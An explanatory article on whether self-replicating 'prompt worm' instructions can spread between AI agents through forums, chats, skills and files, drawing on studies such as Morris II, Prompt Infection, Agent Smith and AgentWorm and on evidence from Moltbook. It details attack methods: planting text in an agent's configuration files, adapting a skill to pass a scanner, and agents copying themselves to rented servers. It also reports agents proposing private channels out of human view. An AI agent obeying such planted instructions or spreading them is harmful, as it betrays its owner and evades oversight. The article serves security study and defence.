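# Could AI agents spread like viruses through online content?

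## What would it mean for AI agents to spread through online content?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that the model can read, remember and act with tools such as a browser or a command line. Agents read web pages, forum posts, emails and chat messages, often written by strangers, and many agents can also post and send messages. An agent could therefore read an instruction on a forum and repeat it in a new post, which other agents then read. In *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*, an article for the technology site Ars Technica, Edwards (2026) called such text a "prompt worm", after the computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. A plainer term is "self-replicating instruction", meaning an instruction that makes any agent that obeys it pass it on to other agents. An agent that holds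 one and passes it on is a carrier, whether or not it does anything else harmful.

### The parts of an agent

Much of the debate concerns one program, OpenClaw. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it in November 2025 as Warelay. It was later called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and got its present name in January 2026. OpenClaw is local agent software, which a person installs on their own computer or server to run an agent with access to their files and accounts. They talk to the agent through a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. The model normally runs on the servers of a provider such as Anthropic or OpenAI. OpenClaw sends text to the provider and carries out the actions requested in the text reply. *AgentWorm*, a security study of the program by Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), reports more than 40,000 active installations, based on the OpenClaw project's own telemetry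 from April 2026.

Everything the model has to work with at a given moment is in its context window, a single run of text. This includes the owner's request, the standing instructions, the web page the agent has just fetched and the latest messages from a group chat. Suppose the owner wants to know when a shop opens. The model replies with a request to fetch the shop's page. The software fetches the page, adds it to the context window and calls the model again, and this time the model writes an answer. According to Zhang and colleagues, the software in OpenClaw's default configuration acts on such requests based on the model's reasoning alone, with no second authorisation. OpenClaw offers a sandbox, a sealed environment that keeps an agent's changes off the host computer, but the owner has to switch it on, according to *Prompt injection*, part of the project's documentation.

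A model retains nothing from one session to the next, so whatever lasts is stored in files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by a research group at Northeastern University that runs several of these agents, lists the main ones: SOUL.md for personality and values, AGENTS.md for operating rules, MEMORY.md for knowledge worth keeping, and a folder of daily notes. All are plain text, and the agent can edit them. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime*, the software copies the main configuration files into the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every request to the model, on the first turn of a new session. If a stranger's sentence gets into one of these files, it returns whenever the agent starts, placed among the owner's own rules. A single edit to a text file is therefore enough for persistence, which means that an instruction the agent has adopted survives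 after the conversation in which it arrived has ended.

Owners can extend an agent with skills, add-on packages of instructions and code that they often download from a public marketplace. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a scholarly overview of the program, cites the network company Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 publicly available agent skills. The makers of these skills did not necessarily mean harm.

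An ordinary chatbot runs only when someone types, but OpenClaw also has a heartbeat, a timer that runs the agent even when nobody is at the keyboard. The default interval is 30 minutes, or an hour for owners who connect through an Anthropic login. At each heartbeat, the software sends the model a short prompt telling it to read a file named HEARTBEAT.md and follow it strictly. The file is a to-do list, with items such as checking the inbox or looking at the calendar, and the agent can rewrite it if someone asks it to.

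Heartbeats made Moltbook possible. Matt Schlicht, an entrepreneur, opened this forum for AI agents on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it in March. Agents post, comment and vote there in topic groups ("submolts"), while people may watch. To join, an owner sends their agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's site, and the agent follows the steps in it. The programmer Simon Willison read that file two days after the launch. In *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*, Willison (2026) drew attention to a step that adds an entry to the agent's heartbeat list, telling it to fetch a certain page from Moltbook at intervals of four hours or more and follow the instructions there. The agents then read and write on the forum without further prompting, although observers dispute how much of the content came from agents rather than the people behind them.

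### Text to consider and text to obey

Prompt injection means placing text in material that an agent reads so that the agent treats the text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (David C, 2025), a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in their CV that tells the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the CV for interview. The model follows that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter supplied the CV as data.

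Older systems also confused data with commands. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity*, describes how telephone networks once carried voices and control signals on the same line, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the switch. The fix, which became standard in the 1980s, was to send control signals through a separate channel that callers could not reach by whistling. Databases have a similar fix, since a programmer can pass a user's input to the database in a form that it will never run as a command. David C argues that language models offer no place to put such a barrier. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text so far, which includes both the owner's order and the stranger's sentence.

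Developers' software labels each stretch of text as coming from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to give each source its proper rank. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well these labels work. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different labels and trained a classifier to tell, from the model's internal activity alone, which label a passage carried. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening. For passages written in the style of the model's own reasoning, the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that they were reasoning when the labels were correct, 83% when there were no labels, and 85% when a label attributed them to the user. This showed that the model was identifying the passages by their style rather than their labels. The demonstration used a single small model, gpt-oss-20b,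 though the researchers found the same tendency in others.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) goes further and offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible as long as a model represents instructions and data in one common space with no enforced separation. The proof doesn't show how often attacks will succeed, and OpenClaw's documentation page on prompt injection cites some rates much lower than the theory might suggest. In a public contest in 2026, with 272,000 attacks across 41 scenarios, 0.5% succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, neither of which is still its maker's newest model. But the page also warns of published success rates above 80% once human attackers adapt to a particular defence.

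The contest also counted an attack as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user. A friendly request to repeat a harmless tip would not count, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful requests is presumably less likely to refuse it. So the 0.5% figure is a poor guide to how readily agents would pass on something harmless.

Better labels may help. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and written warnings as useful but not a hard boundary, and lists several designs that might create one. But *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that such a boundary alone would probably not be enough, because hostile data can still corrupt what an agent does even when the agent follows no outside instruction. This matters for agents that talk to one another, since an argument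 or a false report can change what an agent does without ordering it to do anything.

### Instructions, goals, files and weights

People who speak of AI "spreading" may mean any of four things, and the four have very different requirements.

| What spreads | What is copied | What carries it | What it needs from its host |
|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | A few sentences of text | Posts, messages, web pages, skills | An agent that reads the text, obeys it and is able to post |
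| A goal or attitude | An aim, perhaps in new words each time | Argument, example or role-play in messages between agents | An agent that takes up the aim and keeps it in view or in memory |
| An agent's configuration files | About 50 KB of text | A file transfer, which the agent can make itself | A server, the agent software and access to a model |
| A model's weights | A file of learned numbers, around a terabyte for a large model | A very large file transfer | Hardware powerful enough to run the model |

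When an instruction spreads between agents, the agents don't move. The receiving agent keeps its own model, software and owner, and gains an instruction. Edwards contrasts this with the science-fiction picture of programs that roam the network, and adds that a prompt worm exploits the readiness to follow instructions that makes an agent useful, rather than a flaw in an operating system.

Goal spread happens when an agent adopts a new aim from another agent's message. The agent need not be tricked. Agents that role-play human-like reactions to each other's posts might share a prompt, in Edwards's phrase, "voluntarily, so to speak". Goal spread is also much harder to trace, because the wording can change each time and a search for identical text will miss it. Two agents that run on the same model may also reach the same opinion separately because they share the same training, so resemblance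 is weak evidence of spread. An observer would want to know what the agent was doing before it read the message.

In agent replication, an agent copies its configuration files to set up a second running copy of itself, while the model stays with its provider. *Personality self-replicators*, a March 2026 essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, describes a harmless example. Alice names her agent BobClaw and tells it to make a copy of itself on DigitalOcean, a company that rents out servers. While she sleeps, BobClaw uses her account to create a server, downloads the public OpenClaw code, copies its own files across and starts a second instance. This doesn't require any other agent to read or believe anything.

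Weight replication, in which the model itself is copied to a new machine and runs there, is a much bigger task. The same essay generously estimates an agent's files at a megabyte and puts a model of 500 billion parameters at a terabyte, a million times larger. A slow home connection could upload the megabyte in about a second but would need more than nine days for the terabyte. Some commercial laboratories have begun to guard against such transfers.

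Online content can carry an instruction or a goal from one agent to another, but an agent's files and weights travel by other means. The two kinds of spread can combine if, for example, a post persuades agents to copy their files to new servers. The post would spread as an instruction, and agents that followed it would replicate.

### One post, from reading to reposting

A harmless post on a forum for AI agents might recommend writing dates with the year first so that files sort in the right order. It might end by asking readers to note the tip and include it in their next post.

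Ana's agent wakes on its heartbeat and fetches the latest posts, which puts the tip in its context window along with Ana's own rules. If the model treats the closing request as just something somebody wrote on a forum, the tip may well go no further. But suppose the model treats the request as addressed to itself and easy to grant. The agent then adds "year first in dates, mention this when posting" to its memory file. At a later heartbeat, the software loads that file into a new session. Nothing marks the line as a stranger's among the agent's own notes, and the agent's next post, on a different subject, ends with advice about dates.

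Ben's agent reads that post, though Ben has never heard of Ana or whoever wrote the original. If his agent also adopts the tip, the instruction has made a hop, which is one transmission from a carrier to a new agent.

Zhang and colleagues count an agent as infected only if three conditions hold. The text must be in the agent's core configuration file (persistence), it must take effect by itself at each new session (execution), and the agent must pass it on during its normal work without more help from the attacker (propagation). Ana's agent falls slightly short, since memory files rank below the core configuration in their scheme. Yet an agent could pass the tip on without meeting this standard. It might repost the tip within the same session and then forget it, but the new post would stay up for others to find. Such an agent would post only once, whereas an agent with the tip in its memory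 may post for weeks.

Any of these steps can fail. Whether the tip dies out or spreads throughout the forum depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new carriers that one carrier creates before someone cleans it or shuts it down. The spread grows only if R is above 1.

### The Morris worm

An instruction as mild as the one about dates could still cause trouble, as a self-copying program, or worm, did in 1988. Robert Morris, a graduate student, released it from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the evening of 2 November. The FBI's *The Morris Worm* (2018) estimates that it affected 6,000 machines within 24 hours. The internet then had about 60,000 computers, according to the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history *1988 Morris Worm*, so the worm reached about a tenth of them in a day.

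Edwards recounts that Morris wanted to measure the size of the internet and did not mean to damage it. Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris Worm is* explains that the program checked each computer for an existing copy and was supposed to move on if it found one. Morris then altered it to install itself anyway after seven positive answers, or about 14% of the time. As a result, copies accumulated on computers until they slowed, stalled or failed. The worm destroyed no files, but administrators had to wipe their systems or disconnect them. When Morris tried to send out instructions for removing it, the network was too clogged to deliver them.

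The tip about dates could do harm in the same way. Every agent that reads and reposts it spends its owner's money on model calls, and a forum where every post repeats the same advice is of little use to its members. Unlike the tip, Morris's program exploited particular flaws in the Unix operating system and copied itself exactly. An agent may obey a post on one reading and ignore it on the next, and its paraphrase may leave out the request to pass it on.

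### What would count as spread

Hardly anyone doubts that a text can fool one agent. If a single web page fooled a thousand, that would be a broadcast rather than viral spread, because every copy would come directly from that page and no more would appear once someone took it down. Moltbook's heartbeat entry works the same way. Every agent that joined in the standard way returned to one site for instructions, and Willison worried about what would happen if the site's owner turned on its users or an intruder took it over. The damage might be great and very fast, but it would come from one source that someone could shut off.

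Shared ownership can similarly make a behavior look as if it spread between agents. Edwards reported that in early February 2026, Moltbook had over 770,000 registered agents and roughly 17,000 human accounts behind them, or about 45 agents per person. If 45 agents all start writing dates with the year first, the most likely explanation is that one person told them to.

Evidence can settle whether copies of an instruction lead to further copies among agents with different owners. Ana's agent would have to pick up the instruction from another agent, Ben's agent from Ana's, and a fourth agent from Ben's, without any of the owners asking for it. Records of which posts each agent read, what then changed in its files, and what it posted afterwards could show whether this happened in a particular case.

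## How can an instruction copy itself from one agent to another?

Since 2024, researchers have made instructions copy themselves from agent to agent in laboratories. The early experiments used email assistants, teams of cooperating agents and simulated chat partners, all simpler than the agents that people now install on their own computers. In 2026, researchers did the same on OpenClaw with a worm called AgentWorm. Most of the figures on how often an instruction passes from one agent to the next come from that study.

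### Demonstrations in 2024

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes Morris II, a self-replicating instruction for AI email assistants, named after the 1988 Morris worm. These assistants store incoming emails in a database and, when drafting a message, look up the ones that seem most relevant. An attacker sends one email containing the instruction. When the assistant later looks up that email while drafting a reply to someone else, the model follows the instruction and copies it into the reply, along with private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant stores the reply, and the cycle can repeat without anyone clicking a link or opening an attachment.

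In one configuration, about one in five of the emails that the assistants generated compromised a new assistant. The researchers ran these tests on their own application to avoid releasing a worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which reviews the experiment, describes the test data as 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. It treats the result as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as evidence that one exists in public email. The tests also used early models, which Tom's Hardware's *AI worm infects users via AI-enabled email clients* lists as Gemini Pro, ChatGPT 4.0 and LLaVA.

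Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, tested chains of agents in which the first reads a document and each passes its output to the next. They planted text in the document. One version only made the first agent give the second a command. The other also made every agent repeat the whole text. When each agent saw only part of the earlier conversation, the first version had difficulty spreading past two agents, and only the self-replicating one continued down the chain. GPT-4o was better than the older GPT-3.5 Turbo at ignoring the text, but when it did obey, it copied the text more accurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo more often garbled it or did nothing. As the only defence, labelling each message as the work of another agent lowered the attack's success rate by only 5%.

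Lee and Tiwari also simulated small towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, with one agent carrying the instruction at the start. The instruction reached everyone by turn 4.7 on average in a town of 10, and by turn 6.3 in a town of 20. But it spread through the towns only when its text also induced a model to rate its importance 10 out of 10. The software retrieved only three memories at a time, partly on the basis of that rating. GPT-4o gave the instruction without the added text an average of 1.94, and at that score it died out after three turns.

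*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) used a picture instead of text. Each simulated agent kept an album of recent images. In each round of chat, half the agents picked an image from their album and asked a partner about it, and the partner stored a copy. The researchers altered one picture, in ways a person would hardly notice, so that agents kept choosing it and produced harmful text when they saw it. In a simulation of a million agents, nearly all had produced such text within 27 to 31 rounds. To save computing, the researchers put the picture in 1,024 albums at the start. By their formula, starting from a single album would have added about 14 rounds if every transmission succeeded.

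Agents could also lose the picture, because a full album dropped its oldest image. Let β be the chance that a carrier asking the question passes the picture to its partner, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. Since only half the agents ask questions in any round, the picture spreads only if β is more than twice γ.

Agent Smith is weak evidence about how text would spread on a forum. The researchers computed the picture for the specific models the agents ran on, and the software copied it from album to album, so no model had to reproduce it. When they tried a written instruction for comparison, it infected no agents.

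### How AgentWorm takes hold

The 2024 experiments used applications and simulations that researchers had built for the purpose. Zhang and colleagues instead installed several copies of unmodified OpenClaw, version 2026.3.12, with its default settings. The copies ran on one machine but shared no files and could communicate only through a relay that imitated a group chat. An early version of the paper called the worm ClawWorm and reported 1,800 trials on four models. The later version reports 2,250 trials on five.

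Their worm works in three phases, and they count an agent as infected only after all three. In the persistence phase, a carrier persuades a new agent to write the worm's text into AGENTS.md, its file of operating rules. One entry adds a command to the steps the agent performs at the start of each session, and another adds a rule for group chats. The execution phase comes at the next restart, when OpenClaw loads the file and the agent carries out the command. In the propagation phase, the group-chat rule makes the agent attach the worm's text to its ordinary replies in shared channels.

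This can happen quickly. In a trace the researchers published, an infected agent called Alice greets a newcomer called Bob and suggests some additions to his AGENTS.md. Bob edits the file 25 seconds later. A third agent, Carol, joins the chat 55 seconds after that, and within 35 seconds Bob has sent her the same additions. In his recorded reasoning, Bob treats Alice's request as part of getting set up. He reasons coherently from the false premise that Alice is entitled to tell him how to configure himself. The researchers therefore don't regard this as a conventional jailbreak, in which an attacker gets a model to override its safety training.

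The text can take any of three routes from carrier to newcomer:

- By web page, the carrier posts a link, and the newcomer fetches a page that holds a ready-made set of start-up steps.
- By skill, the carrier recommends an add-on from ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The add-on's setup directions tell the agent to change its own start-up steps.
- By direct message, the carrier copies the text out of its own file and sends it in the chat. It then asks the newcomer to paste back the edited file so that it can check the copy word by word.

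The researchers paired each route with each of three commands. The first collected information about the host computer, the second wasted its resources, and the third fetched further orders from an address the attacker controlled. They ran every combination 50 times on each model. The researchers created the first carrier, the web pages and the skills, but the agents made all later decisions by themselves. A carrier had up to three attempts to pass the instruction to each newcomer, with up to eight conversational turns per attempt.

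To score a trial, the researchers looked for the text in the newcomer's AGENTS.md, restarted the agent, and checked the disk for files the command would have left. They then gave the agent a routine request in a fresh channel and checked whether its answer contained the worm's text, so "propagation" in these trials means that the newcomer sent the text on. They tested separately whether another agent would adopt it.

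### Results on five models

All three phases succeeded in 63% of the trials. The models differed widely.

| Model | Text saved in AGENTS.md | Command carried out | Text sent on | All three | All three at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 96% | 89% | 95% | 84% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 92% | 85% | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| GLM-5 | 64% | 61% | 63% | 56% | 48% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 66% | 62% | 64% | 56% | 46% |
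| Kimi-K2.5 | 65% | 48% | 55% | 40% | 22% |

Minimax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 rarely refused. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of these two models' failures to mechanical problems, such as output that the software couldn't parse. The other three models often declined to edit AGENTS.md at all.

Success depended heavily on the route. Skills succeeded in 82% of trials, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The gap was clearest in GLM-5, where skills succeeded in 90% of trials and the other two routes in 39% each. GLM-5 often rejected what another agent told it in a chat, but it almost always followed an add-on's setup directions. Following them may be reasonable when the agent's owner chose the add-on, but here another agent had recommended it.

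Repetition also helped the worm. The average success rate across the five models rose from about 46% at the first attempt to 63% after the last, and Kimi-K2.5's rate nearly doubled. A model's answers vary from one run to the next, so a second request may succeed where the first failed, even without a better argument. If the attempts had been independent, GLM-5's first-attempt rate of 48% would have risen to about 86% after three, but it reached only 56%. Presumably some combinations of route and command had almost no chance of working on that model, however often the carrier asked.

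Zhang and colleagues' figures suggest that a command's content affects its success, although they conclude that only the route matters. Across all models and routes, the milder command to collect information succeeded in 69% of trials and the command to fetch outside orders in 57%. With GLM-5 by direct message, the rates were 62% and 16%. The more cautious models evidently responded to what the text asked for. A harmless text such as the tip about dates might therefore succeed more often than any of the three commands, but the researchers did not test one.

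The 63% also understates how often the trials produced a carrier, because it leaves out agents that sent the text on without successfully carrying out its command. The researchers call these agents "asymptomatic carriers". Averaged over all five models, agents sent the text on in about 73% of trials. Kimi-K2.5 sent it on in 55% of its trials but completed all three phases in only 40%, so in roughly one trial in seven it spread a command that it had not successfully carried out. Often it had saved the text and then refused the command after the restart. An owner who checks only for suspicious commands would miss these carriers. In a separate test, blocking the commands left the spread almost unchanged, whereas OpenClaw's sandbox stopped it.

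In 90 further trials, the researchers restarted each agent five times, and the text was still in AGENTS.md at the end of every trial. The agents repeated the command after 78% to 90% of restarts on average, depending on the route. This is stronger persistence than Morris II had, because an email in a database does nothing until the assistant retrieves it.

### Over several hops

A worm needs its second and third copies to work as well as the first. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 90 chains of up to five hops each, apparently all on Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the most compliant of the five models. When the worm spread through skills, 96% of hops succeeded and chains averaged 4.8 hops, so most reached the five-hop limit. When it spread through web pages, 86% of hops succeeded and chains averaged 4.1 hops. Through direct messages, 74% succeeded and chains averaged 3.0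 hops.

The low result for direct messages is a little surprising, because they were the most successful route with Minimax-M2.5 in the main trials, at 96%. In those trials, however, the newcomer received the text from a carrier that the researchers had prepared. In a chain, each model writes the text out again for the next one, and the wording becomes less forceful along the way. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a colleague, and the directions for editing the file grew vaguer. A link or skill name is short and hard to garble, and any agent that follows it gets the full original text.

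That fidelity has a drawback for the attacker, because it depends on a single source that somebody could take down. Agents pass along the recommendation, but all the agents in a web-page chain fetch the same page, and all those in a skill chain install the same package. The two routes that copied best are therefore partly broadcasts. Only the direct message has no such source, but it degraded as agents passed it on.

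Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, looked for ways around this weakness by using language models to search for texts whose effect survives summary and paraphrase. They report chains of three hops that passed between different agent programs, with no human action after the first message. They tested three open-source programs, which they don't name because the makers are still preparing fixes, and they have published few numbers. Their work supports the claim that attackers can reduce the obstacle of rewording, but it doesn't show by how much.

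Zha and Wang also examined how text that an agent had written to a file could later return to the model, which AgentWorm did not. They found 31 places in the programs' source code where this could happen. Of these, 26 put the text in the user's turn, where the owner's requests appear, and five put it in the system prompt. Models complied more often with text in the user's turn, though Zha and Wang give the two rates only as "high" and "lower". Files of scheduled tasks, such as a heartbeat list, went into the user's turn. An agent may therefore be more likely to follow a planted instruction in its to-do list than one in the file that defines its rules.

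According to Zha and Wang, the danger arises when a stranger's text gets into a file and the software later shows that file to a model that can still act. A file that an agent can write to is harmless if no model ever reads it back, and so is a file of hostile text read only by a model that cannot act. Zha and Wang conclude that reading can be riskier than writing, which reverses the usual assumption in computer security.

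### Other programs and other channels

Zhang and colleagues also tried AgentWorm on Hermes Agent, a similar program from Nous Research, to find out whether the attack depended on a quirk of OpenClaw. Hermes has two obstacles that OpenClaw lacks. It scans skills when the agent installs them, and at start-up it loads only a short description of each skill, leaving the full text until a conversation needs it. The scanner blocked the original worm every time. The researchers then adapted the skill until it passed the scanner, and this version completed all three phases in 57% of trials, compared with 91% for the skill route on OpenClaw with the same model.

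This test was small, with 60 trials that used only Minimax-M2.5 and only the skill route. The researchers couldn't test the web-page route because Hermes blocks addresses on a local network, where they kept their pages. Even so, the same basic method worked on two programs written by different teams. Hermes's design also made a difference, since success fell by about a third even after the researchers adapted the worm to it.

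A worm can also spread without a chat. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a survey of attacks that begin with prompt injection, describes AgentHopper, a demonstration attack on AI coding assistants. It used git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep their code and its history, to store the instruction and carry it to the next assistant. Repositories are suitable for this because git copies files exactly and many people's assistants may read the same project.

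### What the test network left out

Zhang and colleagues expect AgentWorm to spread more slowly outside their laboratory and to succeed less often at each hop. They tested their agents in a quiet channel. In a real group chat, messages from people and other agents would compete for the model's attention, and somebody might notice one agent asking another to rewrite its configuration. Some owners also restrict what their agents may do. Platforms cut long messages short and remove some content, which could damage the worm's text as it moves between platforms.

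The researchers also wrote their persuasive messages from fixed templates and didn't test which details of the wording mattered, or whether the number of attempts did. Different messages might have given higher or lower rates. And since they prepared the first carrier by hand, the experiment doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to infect a stranger's agent in the first place. The first hop from the prepared carrier is a fair stand-in for that step if the attacker can post in the same channel.

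One difference could instead make spreading easier outside the laboratory. In the laboratory, a carrier gave up on a newcomer after three attempts. Agents that share a real channel for weeks would see the same text many more times, possibly from several carriers. We don't know whether this repetition would eventually get a model to comply or lead its owner to block the sender.

### Stronger models and what attack rates leave out

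Four of the five models in the AgentWorm trials ranked consistently among the ten most used for OpenClaw on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many models. The trials are therefore informative about agents that people were running in early 2026. They are less informative about an agent whose owner pays for a leading model, because the five were not the strongest commercial models and none came from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

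OpenClaw's documentation cites a public contest in which 0.5% of attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that such agents would resist much better. But the gap between that rate and AgentWorm's 40% to 84% isn't a reliable measure of the difference between models, because the contest counted single attacks, AgentWorm counted trials with up to three attempts, and the two defined success differently.

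An attack can succeed without spreading. A web page might trick an agent into leaking a password, which is a serious failure, but the attack spreads only if the agent also passes the text on in a form that works on other agents. Attack success rates from contests may therefore overstate the risk of spread, though they may understate it for harmless text.

A single rate for each model also hides the effect of the route. GLM-5 would look moderately safe in a test that used only web pages and almost defenceless in one that used only skills. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) makes a related criticism of the wider research, arguing that tests on one model can't reveal failures that spread through trust between agents. In its own test, 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents succeeded 31.2% of the time before the researchers added four defences to the system's design, and 4.2% afterwards.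 Xu and Chen (2026), in *Security Attack and Defense Strategies for Autonomous Agent Frameworks*, also list the lack of tests over long periods among the field's main gaps.

An attack that rarely works on a single reading can still succeed on a forum, because agents there read a great deal. If an attack has a 0.5% chance of succeeding each time an agent reads it, and each reading is independent, 200 readings give it a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The AgentWorm trials suggest that repeated readings add less than this in practice, because a model that refuses once is more likely than average to refuse again. But a forum post also reaches many agents. At the same contest figure of 0.5%, a post that 1,000 agents read would succeed with five of them on average, whereas a message to five colleagues would almost always fail.

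The agents on a forum don't all run on the same model, so an instruction can spread among the more compliant ones while the rest ignore it. Capable models are harder to infect, but Lee and Tiwari's comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 Turbo suggests that they may spread an attack more effectively once infected, because they copy more accurately. Even an agent that recognises and refuses an attack can expose new readers to the text by quoting it in full in a warning.

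## Did instructions or goals spread between agents on Moltbook?

Moltbook came closer to a field test of spread than any laboratory trial. Agents with thousands of different owners read and answered one another's posts, and several research groups collected what they wrote. The researchers found many planted instructions and some agents that obeyed one, but nobody has documented an instruction passing from one agent to the next several times. They also found that people were behind much of the behavior that had seemed to be the agents' own.

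### The posts that caused alarm

In the first days after Moltbook launched, people shared screenshots suggesting that its agents were forming their own beliefs and aims. Some agents claimed to follow an invented religion, Crustafarianism, with five tenets, a lobster god and a doctrine that memory survives through backups of SOUL.md. An account named "evil" posted a manifesto calling for a "total purge" of humanity. In other posts, agents seemed to notice that people were watching and proposed moving to private channels. According to TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'*, the former OpenAI researcher Andrej Karpathy called the site "one of the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

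Goals would have spread if agents had picked up a religion or a hostility to humans from strangers' posts and kept it. But the alarming posts were a small part of the forum. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) searched nine days of posts for keywords and classed 0.47% as hostile to humans and 9.92% as friendly to them. (This is a different group from the one that built AgentWorm.) The main community for the Crustafarian religion had 51 subscribers.

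A screenshot also doesn't show who wrote a post. Sharma's *Moltbook hype fades as bot-only social network turns out be 'AI theatre'* cites MIT Technology Review's finding that a person wrote the widely shared post about private spaces that Karpathy had highlighted. Karpathy soon changed his mind and called the site "a dumpster fire".

### Who was posting

The security company Wiz discovered that anyone could read Moltbook's database. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the database showed about 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human accounts, or 88 agents per person. Edwards's earlier figures gave about 45. Most of these agents never posted. Li found 55,932 accounts that posted in the first two weeks.

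The news site 404 Media reported that the open database let people post as any agent they liked, so the agent named above a post may not have written it. Owners could also dictate their own agents' posts without using this security hole. *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*, a report by the security company Zenity Labs, explains that an OpenClaw agent will publish its owner's exact wording if told to, and that the owner can schedule such posts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) adds that owners shape an agent's beliefs and favourite topics through its configuration files.

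An agent might profess Crustafarianism because its owner dictated the post, because its owner gave it a religious personality, or because it read about the religion on Moltbook. Only the last case would involve something spreading between agents.

### Sorting accounts by their rhythm

Li, a management scholar at Tsinghua University, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners', using 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from a 14-day period. The method relies on the heartbeat entry that had agents check Moltbook every four hours or more. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, and an owner who orders a post interrupts that pattern.

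Li measured this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an account's posts divided by their mean. An account that waits 4, 4, 5 and 4 hours between posts has a coefficient of about 0.1. One that waits 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 15 hours has the same average interval but a coefficient of about 1.5. Li classed accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

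By this measure, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced, and 29.9% were in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify.

*Agents in the Wild* offers some independent support. Activity on the forum peaked during North American and European business hours, which Zhang, Mei and colleagues take as a sign that people were running most agents interactively. The pattern could also have arisen because many agents ran on personal computers that their owners switched off at night.

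### How far to trust the classification

Posting rhythm is an imperfect guide to who wrote a post. If an owner schedules dictated posts every four hours, the account will look autonomous. An agent that acts without human input can look human-influenced if it posts only when it finds something worth saying, as Moltbook's heartbeat instructions encouraged. Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or human-influenced to check against, and found no link between an account's rhythm and signs of human involvement in its text, such as advertising.

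Moltbook's outage may have caused a larger error. The site went offline on 31 January because of the exposed database and came back on 3 February. Li says the outage lasted 44 hours, but it was about 68 hours according to the times in the paper. An agent that posted exactly every four hours except during the outage, with 20 normal intervals and one of 68 hours, would have a coefficient of about 1.9 and count as human-influenced. Li describes removing intervals shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the outage. When Li classified accounts over three-day windows instead, the autonomous share was 9.2% just before the outage, 47.9% just after it and 39.3% a few days later. The overall figure of 15.3% therefore depends heavily on the period chosen.

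Li also used the interruption to check the method. The restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Among accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular rhythms, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But elsewhere Li contradicts this, attributing the high autonomous share after the restart to heartbeat-driven agents coming back before the human operators did. And since every agent needed its owner to log it in again, a quick return may show only that the owner was paying attention.

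Li acknowledges completing the study in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. The study is good evidence that people intervened often, but its percentages are rough.

### Where the famous themes began

Li next searched for the first appearance of six themes that had drawn attention and looked at the account behind each.

| Theme | Rhythm of the first account | Fall in share of content after the restart | Li's verdict |
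|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Crustafarianism | Irregular | 2.9-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Cryptocurrency promotion | Irregular | 2.5-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Hostility to humans | In between | 7.2-fold | Probably started by a person |
| Talk of "my human" | Not classifiable | 3.9-fold | Suggested by the site |
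| Secret languages | Not classifiable | 1.6-fold | Mixed |

None of the six began with a clearly autonomous account, but this is limited evidence because two of the first accounts could not be classified and a third fell in between. Li attributed the hostile posts to people mainly because such posts became much rarer after the restart, but that would also have happened if they were a joke that was fading. The search was also crude. For consciousness, the keywords included "awareness" and "existence", and the earliest match was a post about error correction in quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so later posts about consciousness need not have come from it.

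More importantly, a theme can spread between agents even if a person started it. A person wrote the Morris worm, and it still copied itself. If a person invented Crustafarianism and other people's agents took it up after reading about it, then it spread between agents. Li argues against this because, on average, 91% of the themed material appeared in new posts rather than in replies, which looks like broadcasting. But an agent that picks up an idea at one heartbeat and writes about it at the next would also produce a new post, as Ana's agent did with the tip about dates.

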